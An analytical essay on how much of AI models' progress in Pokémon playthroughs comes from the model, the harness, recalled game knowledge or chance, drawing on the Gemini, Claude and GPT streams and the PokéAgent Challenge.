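Changes between the o3 and GPT-5 runs may matter more than changes during them. TechRadar credited GPT-5 with the fall from 18,184 steps to 6,470, and much of it may well be due to the model. But Gemini's action count on Blue fell by almost the same proportion, from about 106,500 to 36,801, between two versions of the same model, while Zhang was also completing the harness. A drop of nearly two thirds therefore doesn't prove that the model is much better unless the harness stayed the same, and no one has said whether Verron's did.

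Even a small change could have a large effect on the step count. Claude's harness let Opus 4.7 send longer sequences of buttons in one turn than earlier versions could. One commenter on *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* thought Opus 4.7 had probably needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress, even though it took fewer steps. Verron could have let GPT-5 send longer sequences too.

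## What the models already knew about Pokémon

Besides getting help from Zhang and Verron, the models could draw on the web pages they were trained on, which very probably included many of the guides to Pokémon Red and Blue that people have written since the 1990s. What a model recalls from these guides counts towards its share of the credit, because it has that knowledge whatever the harness. But recalling a fact, such as that the third gym is in Vermilion City, isn't reasoning.

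Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro on public web documents and other data up to January 2025. Google names no Pokémon sites, but it acknowledges that the model's knowledge of the game can "leak" into its play, sometimes helping a great deal and sometimes interfering.

### Where recall helped

Models can easily remember the order of the badges, which would take a long time to discover by playing. Even the first Claude model to play Red on a stream knew that Erika is the fourth gym leader. A model that knows the order can choose a sensible next goal as soon as it wins a badge.

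Recall also helps in battle. Red and Blue have 15 types of Pokémon, which makes 225 pairings of attacking and defending types, and players mostly learn how well a pairing works by trying it. Gemini trained a Pikachu and a Bellsprout for its rematch with Misty because Electric and Grass attacks are strong against her Water Pokémon. It could have learned this by playing, but it could also have known it beforehand from any guide to the game.

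Some of what looks like reasoning may be recall too. Google's examples of general reasoning include Gemini's plan for catching an Abra, which usually teleports away on its first turn. Gemini had its Pikachu paralyse the Abra with Thunder Wave, making it less likely to escape and easier to catch, and the plan worked after several attempts. The plan is sound, but it is common advice among players.

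*Research Notes* describes April 2025 tests in which o3 remembered the opening of Red well enough to reach the choice of a first Pokémon about as fast as possible. It then got the positions of the three Poké Balls wrong by two squares and wandered around the laboratory for hundreds of actions. Knowing the story didn't help it once it had misjudged where things were on the screen.

Models differ in how precisely they remember the games. In qingze's *The Brave Wanderer* (2026), the small model qwen3.8-27b listed FireRed's three starting Pokémon as Chikorita, Totodile and Treecko, which come from two later generations. Claude Fable 5 wrote "Oak's Parcel" in its notes 141 turns before the item appeared in the game.

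Kimi K3, a Chinese model, falls in between. qingze's *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone* (2026) describes it as knowing the story but not the map. Fable 5 cost 4.5 times as much per action as K3, but reaching the same point in Viridian Forest cost $21.85 with Fable 5 and $16.45 with K3. If those prices held throughout, K3 needed about 3.4 times as many actions. The article attributes most of the difference to K3's unfamiliarity with the map, though Fable 5 may also play better.

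### The search for TEA

The clearest case of recall doing harm is Gemini's search in Blue for TEA, an item that doesn't exist in the original games. In Red and Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys a drink from a vending machine (Fresh Water, Soda Pop or Lemonade) and gives it to him. In FireRed and LeafGreen, the 2004 remakes, he wants TEA instead.

Gemini drew on its knowledge of the remakes, where the player has to give a guard an item called TEA. Google reports that at several points Gemini wrongly treated the item as necessary, and that it spent "many, many hours" trying to find it or give it to the guard.

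Gemini correctly remembered that a thirsty guard would let the player through in exchange for a drink, but it had the wrong item. The mistake was probably harder to notice because everything else Gemini could check matched its memory. A newcomer who knew only that the guard was thirsty might try any drink. Gemini had little reason to consider the vending machine because its memory already supplied an answer.

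The same kind of mix-up could happen with type match-ups. In Red and Blue, Ghost attacks have no effect on Psychic Pokémon, but in Crystal and later games they do double damage. A model that has seen more text about the later games would probably get this wrong in Blue.

*Research Notes* describes what looks like the opposite problem. Claude, Gemini and o3 all knew that the player first meets Professor Oak in the grass north of Pallet Town. But they often mistook an assistant in Oak's laboratory for him and spent hundreds of actions trying to advance the story, even after talking to the assistant more than once. *Research Notes* concludes that the models could not treat their own knowledge of the game as more credible than "random text in their context".

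Context poisoning could explain both why Gemini relied on a false memory over the game and why the models relied on a false observation over a correct memory. Once Gemini had written TEA into its goals, the false memory was part of the context, as was the claim that the assistant was Oak. On this explanation, the models followed the belief they had written down, whether it came from training or from the screen.

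### Playing as a newcomer

For the second Blue run, Zhang prompted Gemini to play as someone completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events, item locations and where wild Pokémon appear. Google says this was meant to prevent false memories like the one about TEA, and to make the run a cleaner test of whether Gemini could reason its way through the game.

Google thinks the instruction at least partly worked, but it doesn't list the false beliefs Gemini avoided. The newer version of the model might have made fewer such mistakes even without the instruction.

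Google is similarly vague about the "few critical places" where the prompt may have kept Gemini from using correct knowledge. The Seafoam Islands might be one, because someone who had read a guide would probably have known the easy sea route that Gemini took in the first run. But Gemini might have gone through the cave there for some other reason.

*claude plays pokemon* describes a milder precaution on Hershey's stream, where the system prompt reminded Claude not to trust its own knowledge of the game.

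The second run was an imperfect test because the instruction could change how Gemini behaved but couldn't remove anything from its weights. Gemini could have headed for the right town because it remembered something, then given a different reason. The topics Google lists as covered by the instruction also don't include type match-ups or the effects of moves, so Gemini was presumably free to use what it knew about battles.

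Gemini could also have used recall more directly in the second run. Zhang's *Gemini Plays Pokemon* page from June 2025, which describes that run, still says that Guidance Gemini wrote a "Walkthrough" from its training data. If that part was up to date, one Gemini instance was playing as a newcomer while another told it from memory what to do next. Zhang may have also told Guidance Gemini to act as a newcomer, or he may have left an old answer on the page. If he did neither, the second run reduced Gemini's use of recall by much less than the prompt suggests.

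### The trap on Cycling Road

Google's best evidence that the model could do more than recall what it already knew is that Gemini used Fly to escape Cycling Road, where the slope and the harness's pause between button presses had trapped it.

Google argues that the solution cannot have come from the training data because this situation can never arise in the ordinary game. This is a good but limited argument. Nobody would have written a guide to a trap that only Zhang's harness could create. Gemini had to recognise that the usual ways out had failed and find another.

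But Gemini could escape this trap without a guide to it, because every guide explains what Fly does and Gemini could try each way of leaving a place until one worked. Google points out that players typically escape with an Escape Rope or the move Dig, rather than Fly. Gemini tried those two first, although they work only in places such as caves, so its memory of what players normally do may have slowed it down.

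The escape also took four hours, or around 500 turns at half a minute each. A person who knew what Fly does would probably have thought of it much sooner. Gemini had some luck too, since it had already taught Fly to one of its Pokémon. The escape is still modest evidence of reasoning, because Gemini applied a familiar move to a problem it could not have read about.

The pathfinder's routes may be better evidence, although Google makes less of them in this respect. Guides do contain maps of the Rocket Hideout and Route 13, but the pathfinder had to produce a list of moves from Gemini's current square, using a text map in Zhang's own format. It is hard to see how a model could recite that. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the same training cutoff and often failed to find much simpler routes, so having been trained on similar material was not enough. (A smaller model also tends to remember less, which makes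 this comparison less than conclusive.)

Gemini's trouble in Crystal supports the same conclusion. Guides give the order for flipping the switches in the Goldenrod Underground, but Gemini spent days on them and wrote out a truth table. It evidently could not readily recall the solution, whatever else it remembered about the game.

### How different is an altered game?

Changing the game is another way to test for recall. Karten and colleagues report that Gemini beat the Elite Four in Yellow Legacy on hard mode, but the game may not have been new to Gemini.

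Yellow Legacy is close to Yellow, though. It keeps the region, story and gyms, and mostly changes the battles, including many Pokémon's strengths and moves and the teams that trainers use. A player could still use a guide to Yellow to learn where to go, what to fetch and which gym leader comes next, but the guide would be much less reliable about the Elite Four's teams. The win is therefore better evidence that Gemini could adapt its battle tactics than that it could find its way through an unfamiliar game. That fits with Gemini's roughly 20 attempts at the Elite Four, during which it kept rewriting its battle instructions. Fans also publish documentation for modifications like this one, and some of it may have been in the training data.

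*The Brave Wanderer* used a game much less like anything in the guides. qingze gave Claude Fable 5 a Chinese translation of *Pokémon Edición Team Rocket*, a Spanish fan-made game released in January 2026 in which the player joins the criminals. Fable 5 had already played FireRed in the same harness, which provided a screenshot, the model's own notes and a tool for pressing buttons. Each run lasted 2,000 actions.

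| | FireRed | Team Rocket game |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | First badge, then halfway along Route 3 | Middle of the first mission |
| The same progress for a human | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Output tokens | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Repeated conversations | 6 | 34 |
| Updates to its notes | 68 | 66 |

Fable 5 made about a third as much progress in the fan-made game as in FireRed, at a higher cost. Using the middle of each range, progress equal to an hour of human play cost about $27 in FireRed and $136 in the fan-made game, roughly five times as much. qingze also reports that Fable 5 completed ten times as much of the main story in FireRed, but that is mostly because the fan-made game is much longer.

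The model mainly had trouble finding its way. It walked past a building that looked like a Pokémon Center and later received a quest that would take it to the Pokémon Center on that island. Nearly seven hours after first seeing the building, it was still guessing where the Center might be. It wasn't playing carelessly, since it updated its notes as often as before and won a rematch after writing a plan for it.

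The whole gap can't be credited to recall, because the new game's opening maze is far harder than Pallet Town, as qingze points out, and each game was run only once. Fable 5 also started the new game with some relevant knowledge, although the article's table lists it as having "zero knowledge". The fan-made game reuses FireRed's engine, so menus and battles work in familiar ways, and the player's base is a building from FireRed that Fable 5 recognised. If both games had been equally hard, the comparison would therefore have underestimated how much the model gained from its knowledge of Pokémon as a whole.

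qingze proposes a better test, in which the model would play FireRed with its map secretly rearranged. The graphics, rules and story would stay the same, but the model's memory of the geography would become misleading. This would isolate the value of knowing the map, which is probably the most useful thing in a guide for a model that navigates badly.

The gap would probably have been smaller on Zhang's stream. Fable 5 had to rely on its notes to remember the island, while Gemini had an explored-area map that recorded every exit it had seen, so it couldn't lose track of a building it had already found. Recall and the harness can partly replace each other, so a model with a thin harness depends more on what it remembers.

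### Could o3 or GPT-5 look things up?

A model with web access could have read a guide during the game, which would have been more useful than remembering one. For example, a single query would probably have ended Gemini's search for TEA.

There is no record of o3 or GPT-5 searching the web on Verron's stream, but no statement rules it out. Neither the announcement in the *Livestream* thread nor Mein-MMO's account of GPT-5 mentions a web search, though both would have been obvious places to do so. The viewers who complained at length about how o3 played don't mention one either. Both models can search the web in ChatGPT, but a developer who builds his own program around them decides whether to include that tool. So they probably played without web search, though only Verron could confirm this.

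There is stronger evidence that Gemini played without looking things up. Gemini can use Google Search when a developer allows it, but Zhang's description of his harness doesn't mention a search tool, and he says the Walkthrough didn't come from an outside source.

A developer can also put a guide into the harness without connecting it to the web. Karten and colleagues' strong baseline, a hand-built harness, contains a type chart, a damage calculator and a prepared list of objectives, which together give the model much of what a guide would. GPT-5 also had a list of goals, but it isn't clear whether GPT-5 wrote it from its own memory and judgement or Verron wrote it. If Verron did, GPT-5 was following a short guide, and the harness deserves some of the credit for its 6,470-step run.

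## Different models in the same harness

A developer can find out how much a model contributes by running another model in the same harness. In the notation introduced for Gemini and Claude, this means comparing P(A, Zhang) with P(B, Zhang). Both models get the same map, instructions and tools, so the harness alone can't explain why one gets further.

A gap between models measured in one harness holds only for that harness. In 2026 experiments, Karten and colleagues had three sizes of Gemini 3 play Pokémon Emerald for 24 hours at a time, with at least three runs in each condition. They counted how many milestones each model reached out of 31, the last of which was the third gym. With only the screen, a text map and the buttons, the largest model, Pro, reached 98% of them, Flash reached 77%, and the smallest, Flash-Lite, reached 20%. In a harness that revised its own prompt, helpers, skills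 and notes, Pro reached 100%, while Flash-Lite fell to between 3% and 13%. So Pro's lead over Flash-Lite was 78 percentage points in the first harness and at least 87 in the second. Each figure is a fair measure of how much the choice of model mattered in that harness.

A harness may also suit one model better than another. Zhang developed his while watching Gemini 2.5 Pro fail, and 2.5 Pro wrote most of the instructions for the harness's two helpers. The harness therefore addresses 2.5 Pro's weaknesses and may not address those of another model.

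### Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller 2.5 Flash on Pokémon Blue using Zhang's harness. Both models started with Charmander, so neither run was one of the two completed runs, in which Gemini chose Squirtle.

Using the same starter was a sensible precaution. Charmander is a Fire type, and the first two gym leaders use Rock and Water Pokémon, which are strong against Fire. Gemini had started with Charmander in the run where it lost to Misty, the second leader, and then trained for a long time. If Pro had started with Squirtle and Flash with Charmander, the choice of starter would have caused some of Flash's delay.

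Google charted the models' progress in both hours and actions. Flash needed more actions than Pro but took less time over each one, and the hours chart reflects both differences. If Flash took 20 seconds per action and Pro took 40, for example, Flash could use twice as many actions and reach the same point in the same time. Google gave the hours chart the heading "The model matters", so Pro evidently kept its lead even with Flash's speed taken into account.

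The size of the lead is uncertain because not every run reached every milestone. Google marks the chart with an X where a run stopped and treats that time as a lower bound for the next milestone. If, for example, Flash stopped after 200 hours without a badge that Pro had won after 100, Flash would need at least twice as long as Pro for that badge, but it might need ten times as long or never win it.

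It is also a little unclear which parts Google swapped, because the harness's helpers were instances of 2.5 Pro. Flash's trouble with long routes suggests that it also served as the pathfinder in this test. If so, Google changed the player and its helpers together. That is the right test for a developer choosing a model, but it can't be used to tell whether Flash was worse at choosing goals or only at finding routes.

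Even so, this is the cleanest comparison of two models from the 2025 streams. It partly addresses Bradshaw's worry that Pokémon runs might test only the harness, because the two models did not perform equally well in Zhang's harness. But it doesn't include Claude or o3, and Google doesn't mention repeating either run.

### How much identical runs vary

A model can play very differently from one run to the next, so repeated runs matter. The best figures on this come from the PokéAgent Challenge, for which Karten and colleagues ran five models more than once each in the same harness. The models played Pokémon Emerald up to the first gym leader, passing 15 milestones on the way.

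The harness was substantial. Without any harness, models made almost no progress. A coordinating model could call an A* pathfinder, look up stored discoveries and send problems to helpers. One helper handled battles, one solved gym puzzles, one checked whether a goal was complete, and one tried to work out why the agent was stuck.

Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest model, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes, while average human players took 1 hour 22 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached every milestone, but its runs took from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes and cost three to four times as much as Gemini's. GPT-5.2 was between the Gemini models and Claude in both time and cost.

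In the PokéAgent Challenge, Gemini 3 Flash finished sooner than Gemini 3 Pro in the same harness, though it needed more actions. Unlike on the streams, the game kept running while the model thought, so time spent thinking added to the finishing time.

Claude's slowest run took 3.2 times as long as its fastest, although the model and the harness were the same. Some variation is unavoidable because the game contains chance and a language model can give different replies to the same input. Karten and colleagues describe context poisoning, under another name, as typical of Claude models. It could make the spread much wider, because a false belief that the model picks up early in one run might add ten hours that a run without it avoids.

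This means that a comparison based on one playthrough per model could rank two models in either order. A hypothetical rival that always takes 10 hours would look more than 50% slower than Claude if compared with Claude's fastest run, but twice as fast if compared with its slowest.

The true spread may also be wider than the range the organisers observed. If runs are independent, the next run is as likely as any earlier one to be the longest, and as likely to be the shortest. After *n* runs, the chance that the next one falls outside the observed range is 2/(*n* + 1), which is one half after three runs and one third after five.

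A whole game should vary less than its opening, relative to its length. If it consisted of nine independent stretches, each as variable as the first, the relative spread of the total would be about a third of that for one stretch. The spread probably shrinks less in real playthroughs, because a false note or a weak team carries over from one stretch to the next, and a single bad maze can outweigh everything else.

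Some comparisons are still useful despite variation on this scale. Even Claude's fastest run took 2.7 times as long as Gemini 3 Flash's average, a gap that would be hard to explain by luck. But it would be unwise to read much into a difference of, say, 30% between two single runs.

Karten and colleagues add that their results measure model and harness together, so even these differences do not reflect "raw" ability alone. This caution is reasonable, since Claude might have done better in a harness with stricter checks on what it wrote down.

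### Gemini 3 Pro against Gemini 2.5 Pro

Zhang ran a longer comparison in November 2025, with Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Crystal side by side. He started the race the day after publishing his first impressions of Gemini 3 Pro, according to the opening of his write-up, which alphabetting shared. By the time Gemini 3 Pro had won all 16 badges and beaten Red, 2.5 Pro had four badges.

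Luck is unlikely to explain all of a gap this wide, but one obstacle contributed a lot to it. Karten, Zhang and colleagues report that the two models diverged most at the Olivine Lighthouse, a tower where the player has to drop through a pit in the floor at one point to get further up. Gemini 3 Pro at first treated the pits as dangerous, but after trying safer ideas it stepped into one and went on to clear the tower. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept repeating the same bad assumptions, and it had used 16,403 turns by the time it won the Fog Badge, normally the fourth. Gemini 3 Pro finished the entire game in about 24,000 turns.

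Trying the last remaining option after the others have failed is a skill, and 2.5 Pro escaped from Cycling Road in a similar way. But if 2.5 Pro had walked into a pit by accident, it might have saved thousands of turns. Zhang would have needed to run several races to find out how often each model gets past the tower quickly.

The newer model was also ahead before then. At comparable early milestones, it had used roughly half as many turns and about 60% fewer tokens. That works out to roughly a fifth fewer tokens per turn, so it wasn't simply saving turns by thinking longer over each one.

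Gemini 3 Pro saved some turns by fitting more button presses into each one, rather than by making better decisions. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's summary of Zhang's account, the model wrote its tool for sending sequences of button presses when a restriction in the harness got in the way of renaming a Pokémon. It deserves credit for writing the tool itself.

The screenshots also helped Gemini 3 Pro in ways they had not seemed to help 2.5 Pro on Blue. In the eighth gym, the player has to push boulders through holes, and the data from the game's memory didn't show which ones had fallen. Gemini 3 Pro went in circles until it checked the screenshot. The text also left out the opponent's remaining health in battle, so the model estimated it from the bar on the screen. So the result of Zhang's ablation on Blue evidently depended on the model. But in their account of the PokéAgent Challenge, Karten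 and colleagues cite Zhang's comparison as evidence that errors in reading the screen remained a major cause of failure in both models.

Gemini 3 Pro also wasted hours by assuming that Left and Right controlled the in-game radio, when the correct buttons were Up and Down. It generally noticed and fixed its tool-calling mistakes, whereas 2.5 Pro often did not. It also fought more efficiently, calculating damage during battles and accounting for the weather, while 2.5 Pro spent too much time on training.

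Each model wrote its own helpers and notes, so the harnesses were less alike here than in Google's test of 2.5 Pro and Flash. Gemini 3 Pro's lead came partly from writing better tools.

### Which Crystal figures are measurements

Some of the totals reported for this race are projections, and the largest come from an estimate of how long 2.5 Pro would have taken to finish. Quantum Zeitgeist gives 69 days and more than 15 billion tokens for 2.5 Pro, compared with 17 days and 1.88 billion tokens for Gemini 3 Pro.

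The 69 days seem to be extrapolated from badges, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had a quarter of them after 17 days, and four times 17 is 68. That assumes every badge takes equally long, which is doubtful. The last eight are in Kanto, where the player arrives with a strong team, so 2.5 Pro might have sped up. It might also have got stuck at another obstacle like the lighthouse and never finished. The claim of an eightfold advantage for Gemini 3 Pro seems to come from the projected tokens, because 15 divided by 1.88 is 8. Zhang's measurements support a smaller advantage, about two to one in turns over the early part of the game.

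AIgazine reports that Gemini 3 Pro beat Red in around 24,178 turns and that 2.5 Pro finished in about 42,108. The claim about 2.5 Pro can't be right if that model had only four badges, and the projection of its finishing time also implies that it hadn't finished.

The figure of 42,108 is most likely the number of turns 2.5 Pro had taken when the race ended. Gemini 3 Pro's run lasted 424.5 hours. If 2.5 Pro took 42,108 turns in that time, it averaged 36 seconds per turn, close to the 40 seconds it averaged in its June run on Blue. The token count is also consistent with this explanation. A quarter of the projected 15 billion tokens is 3.75 billion, or about 89,000 per turn, compared with about 78,000 for Gemini 3 Pro. However, it would mean that 2.5 Pro played more than 25,000 turns after the Fog Badge without winning a fifth badge, which is a very long time even for a model prone to loops.

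| Figure | Model | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 badges and a win over Red | Gemini 3 Pro | Quantum Zeitgeist | Measured |
| 1.88 billion tokens | Gemini 3 Pro | Quantum Zeitgeist | Measured |
| 24,178 turns | Gemini 3 Pro | AIgazine | Measured |
| 4 badges | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Quantum Zeitgeist | Measured when Gemini 3 Pro finished |
| 16,403 turns to the Fog Badge | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Karten and colleagues | Measured |
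| 42,108 turns | Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIgazine | Probably measured, but not a finish |
| 69 days | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Quantum Zeitgeist | Projected |
| More than 15 billion tokens | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Quantum Zeitgeist | Projected |

Of these, the early comparison of turns and tokens has the best source, because Zhang is one of the paper's two lead authors. The hours are the least useful for comparing the models, because overloaded servers delayed Gemini 3 Pro much more often than 2.5 Pro, according to Zhang's write-up as quoted in alphabetting's thread. 2.5 Pro therefore had more time to play but still fell far behind.

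The paper on the PokéAgent Challenge reports that Gemini 3 Pro completed a game in 173 hours, but doesn't name the game. This might be a different playthrough, since models had finished several games by early 2026. It could also be the Crystal run without the downtime, which would average a plausible 26 seconds per turn. The 173 hours shouldn't replace the 424.5 hours for Crystal until someone links them to a particular game.

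### From o3 to GPT-5

On Verron's stream, o3 finished Red in 18,184 steps and GPT-5 in 6,470, a drop by a factor of 2.8. TweakTown attributed the drop to fewer hallucinations, better spatial skills and better planning. These are all plausible in a newer model, but they can explain the whole drop only if Verron gave both models the same harness.

Nobody has established whether he did. The clearest outline of his harness from that period is an entry in a table by Karten and colleagues. It lists the screenshot, the character's location, the party's stats, money and tile colours. The model could press buttons and had a "self-built" minimap, a goal tracker and a notepad. The entry lists no pathfinder, which makes it more likely that the models planned their own routes.

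The entry describes the system only as it was in mid-2025. The o3 run began in late May and GPT-5 finished in August, so the harness could have changed between the two runs. Karten and colleagues note that the developers of all these streams kept working on them and later added features such as self-reflection, but don't say when.

If the harness did change, then *h* × *m* = 2.81, where *h* is the reduction factor due to the harness and *m* is the factor due to the model. Assuming a value for one determines the other.

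| Reduction due to the harness | Reduction due to the model |
|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 2.81 |
| 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 1.5 | 1.87 |
| 2 | 1.41 |
| 2.81 | 1 (no effect) |

Each of these rows is plausible. A change that let GPT-5 send longer button sequences could easily cut the number of steps by a quarter or a half without improving its play. A harness change could also have increased the step count, in which case the model's improvement was greater than 2.81.

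Even if we knew *h*, the model's percentage share of the steps saved would depend on which change we counted first. Suppose the harness halved the steps, as in the fourth row. If we change the harness first, the count falls from 18,184 to 9,092, and the new model then cuts it to 6,470. The model gets credit for 2,622 of the 11,714 steps saved, or 22%. If we change the model first, it cuts the count from 18,184 to 12,940, and its share is 45%. It is safer to say that the model cut the steps by a factor of 1.4, which is the same in either order, than to give it a percentage of the credit.

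Judging by the step counts at the fourth badge, o3 took at least 2.5 times as many steps as GPT-5 before that point and up to 3.3 times as many after it. Because GPT-5 was ahead in both parts of the game, it is unlikely that most of the gap came from o3 getting stuck in one maze or from Verron fixing a single obstacle. But either a better model or longer button sequences could have reduced the number of steps throughout the game.

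Luck could also have contributed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's slowest run in the PokéAgent Challenge took 3.2 times as long as its fastest, which is larger than the 2.8-fold difference between o3 and GPT-5. The comparison is loose because Claude's runs covered only the opening of a different game and had the widest spread of the models tested. Full playthroughs should vary less, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the difference between o3 and GPT-5.

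GPT-5 was therefore probably the better player, but the size of its advantage is unknown. TechRadar called the result a record, which is fair for the model and harness together. Verron could isolate the model's contribution by running o3 again in GPT-5's harness, ideally several times.

His next change of model had a very different effect. On Crystal, GPT-5.1 took almost as many steps as GPT-5 in little more than half the hours, so the average step fell from 76 seconds to 41. If the harness stayed the same, GPT-5.1 made about as many decisions but made them faster. GPT-5 may already have played Crystal in about as few steps as the harness allowed, or one of the two runs may have been unusually lucky or unlucky.

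Claude's history on Hershey's stream has the same problem over a longer period. The essay *on getting unstuck* describes more than a year of new models that gradually improved at memory, spatial reasoning and avoiding tunnel vision, until one was just good enough to finish Red. It also attributes some of the progress to added tools. A long series of models is better evidence of steady improvement than a single pair, because it's unlikely that each new model did better by luck. But if the harness was improving too, the series can't show how much of the progress came from the models.

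### GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro on Crystal

GPT-5.1 finished Crystal in about 108 hours, and Gemini 3 Pro took 424.5. This roughly fourfold difference can't be credited to the models alone, because the harnesses also differed. Zhang gave a similar caution in May 2025, when his stream, *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, ran alongside Claude's. He told viewers that it was "purely for fun" and not a serious race.

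| Hours to finish Crystal | Verron's harness | Zhang's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 108 | Unknown |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Unknown | 424.5 |

We need results for both models in at least one harness to compare the models, and for at least one model in both harnesses to compare the harnesses. The two known numbers are for different models in different harnesses, so we can't make either comparison.

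Either model could be faster, depending on the values in the unknown cells. Suppose Gemini 3 Pro would take 90 hours in Verron's harness and GPT-5.1 would take 500 in Zhang's. Gemini would then be faster in both, and GPT-5.1's apparent lead would come entirely from Verron's harness. If the missing numbers were 200 and 250 hours instead, GPT-5.1 would be faster in both. Each model could also be faster in the harness that had been tuned for it.

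Zhang's column is likely to show slower times because Gemini 3 Pro lost time to overloaded servers and had to write many of its own tools as it played. Counting steps removes the downtime but not the other differences. Gemini's 24,178 turns are 2.6 times GPT-5.1's 9,454 steps, a smaller gap than the one in hours, but a turn in one harness did not cover the same amount of play as a step in the other. Where each run ended also needs checking, because a player can stop Crystal at the Champion or go on to Red, as Gemini did. A run that ended at the Champion would leave out eight badges.

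Karten and colleagues report that in the PokéAgent Challenge, a team called Deepest reached the first badge in 2 hours 4 minutes using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The organisers' own harness averaged about 2 hours 24 minutes with the newer Gemini 3 Flash. But Deepest had given its agent a guidebook with advice for each milestone and pictures of the buildings it had to find, so the times don't show that the older Flash is the better model.

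## The same model with more harness, less harness or almost none

To measure what a harness contributes, you have to keep the model the same and change the harness. The streams never did this cleanly. When Claude finished Red in 2026, a reader of *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* asked whether earlier versions of Claude would also do better in the new harness. The reply was that nobody knew for certain, and that the game is too long and expensive to be a rigorous benchmark. The existing comparisons mostly cover the first few hours of a game.

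### Three models in a thin harness

*Research Notes*, by an anonymous developer, began in April 2025 with a simple harness that Hershey had published, which sent the model a screenshot and some text about the state of the game. The developer ran Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 in it on Pokémon Red, and added a feature whenever a model kept failing in the same way. The notes are an informal record rather than an experiment, and give no scores or counts of runs. Every 2,000 steps cost about $30, and that many steps typically got a model as far as the second town.

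All three models had trouble with the first room. They usually headed for the bed or a potted plant, stating confidently that the stairs were there, then wandered for 50 to 70 actions until they hit the real stairs by accident. Only o3 went straight to the stairs, on one of several tries. In another run, it spent hundreds of actions in the bedroom treating the bed as a staircase. Later it mistook something else for a Pokémon Center for 800 actions, which cost about $100. Claude was better than the others at noticing that its earlier claims were nonsense.

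| Addition | What the developer saw |
|---|---|
| Coordinates written on the screenshot | Claude could tell which square was which, so it aimed the navigation tool better |
| Red squares on blocked ground, cyan on open ground | Necessary for halfway competent walking, though models still walked into red squares |
| The name of the current location, from game memory | Models stopped inventing locations once the prompt insisted that the name was always right |
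| Labels that the model placed on the map | A small benefit, but a wrong label could distract the model for hundreds of actions |
| Blue squares on ground the model had already visited | Only a slight benefit |
| A second instance as critic | More help than harm, though it sometimes repeated a hallucination |
| A text map that the model drew itself | Probably harmful |

The additions that helped most gave the model a fact it could not reliably see. Those that depended on the model to record things correctly did worse, because the harness then fed the model's mistakes back to it as information. The blue squares were an exception, because they were accurate but the models mostly ignored them.

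The prompt's wording also mattered. Claude used the blue squares much better in Viridian Forest, an early maze, once the prompt told it to perform a "depth-first search" with them. It made a credible attempt but gave up just short of the exit.

The models also needed information in different formats. When the game's text and picture came only as the result of a tool call, o3 often failed to read them, so the developer moved them into a separate message. Gemini needed all the text in one block before the screenshot. Using an identical harness for every model can therefore put one of them at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to Pokémon.

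*Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold* describes a later version, which labeled every unexplored square "CHECK HERE". It also told the critic to trust data from the game's memory most, then the model's knowledge of the game, and the model's own map labels and visual perception least. A code-drawn map worked better as a list of coordinates than as a picture made of characters, but the models still weren't good at the game with all these changes.

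The developer was not convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better than Claude in the same harness. Gemini might have got further on its stream only because it could recognise the small trees that Cut removes. Claude could not recognise them, and the developer had not yet tested whether Gemini could. The developer's doubt gives only weak support to Zhang's view that his framework explained Gemini's lead over Claude, because the tests rarely got past the first hour or two of the game and most of the obstacles where the streams differed came later.

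### Emerald with and without a harness

The PokéAgent Challenge tested a wider range of harnesses on its 15-milestone route through the start of Pokémon Emerald. The raw models made almost no progress. Karten and colleagues describe them wandering aimlessly, repeating failed actions or getting stuck in conversations.

The organisers then tried Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, general-purpose harnesses that software developers use to let a model write and run code. These did impressively at first for harnesses not designed for games. Over thousands of decisions, though, the agents made false assumptions about how far they had got and could not work out where they were in the sequence of milestones. The same underlying models finished the route in the purpose-built harness that the organisers used to compare five models.

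According to the organisers, the coding harnesses and the purpose-built one all supplied the picture, a map, the party and the bag, and all had a pathfinder. The purpose-built harness also stored discoveries, included helpers for checking goals and getting unstuck, and had the model plan a route at the start. The difference in results therefore seems to come more from memory, planning and checking than from vision or pathfinding. The organisers didn't report removing these parts one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

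The organisers found one addition, a Pokémon wiki, that could make play worse, and they left it out. The agent sometimes retrieved contradictory information from it or followed advice for a different version of the game, much as Gemini had done from memory when it looked for TEA in Blue.

Heatz, the winning team, used a language model only before the run. The model divided the route into subgoals, wrote a program to reach each one, and revised the programs that failed. Small neural networks then learned to imitate the programs and improved on them with practice. The networks reached the first badge in 40 minutes 13 seconds, while the fastest entry in which a language model played took 1 hour 29 minutes. A harness that contains this much of the solution leaves very little for a model to decide during play.

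The near-zero result for raw models may also soon be out of date. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), an October test of agents, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 all reached the first badge in Pokémon Blue. Kimi K3 got only as far as collecting the Pokédex, an electronic encyclopedia the player receives early in the game. Opus 5 was the fastest at 160,021 frames, or about 45 minutes of game time, roughly four times the human record. It was three times as fast as Grok, a difference that a badge count wouldn't show. But the test used agents rather than bare models, so it doesn't show that newer models can do without a harness.

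### A harness in five parts

Karten and colleagues propose describing every system by five things:

- state, meaning what the model receives about the game;
- tools, meaning what it can call on besides its own reasoning;
- memory, meaning what the system keeps from one request to the next;
- feedback, meaning how the system judges its results and corrects itself;
- fine-tuning, meaning any extra training of the model for the task.

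Their entry for the Gemini stream mostly fits the later harness, in which Gemini wrote its own tools. The table therefore has a separate column for the Blue harness, based on the accounts by Google and Zhang.

| | Gemini on Blue | Gemini, later in 2025 | GPT on Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Screenshot with grid, position, party, tile labels, explored-area map | Screenshot, positions of objects, tile properties | Screenshot, location, party, money, tile colours |
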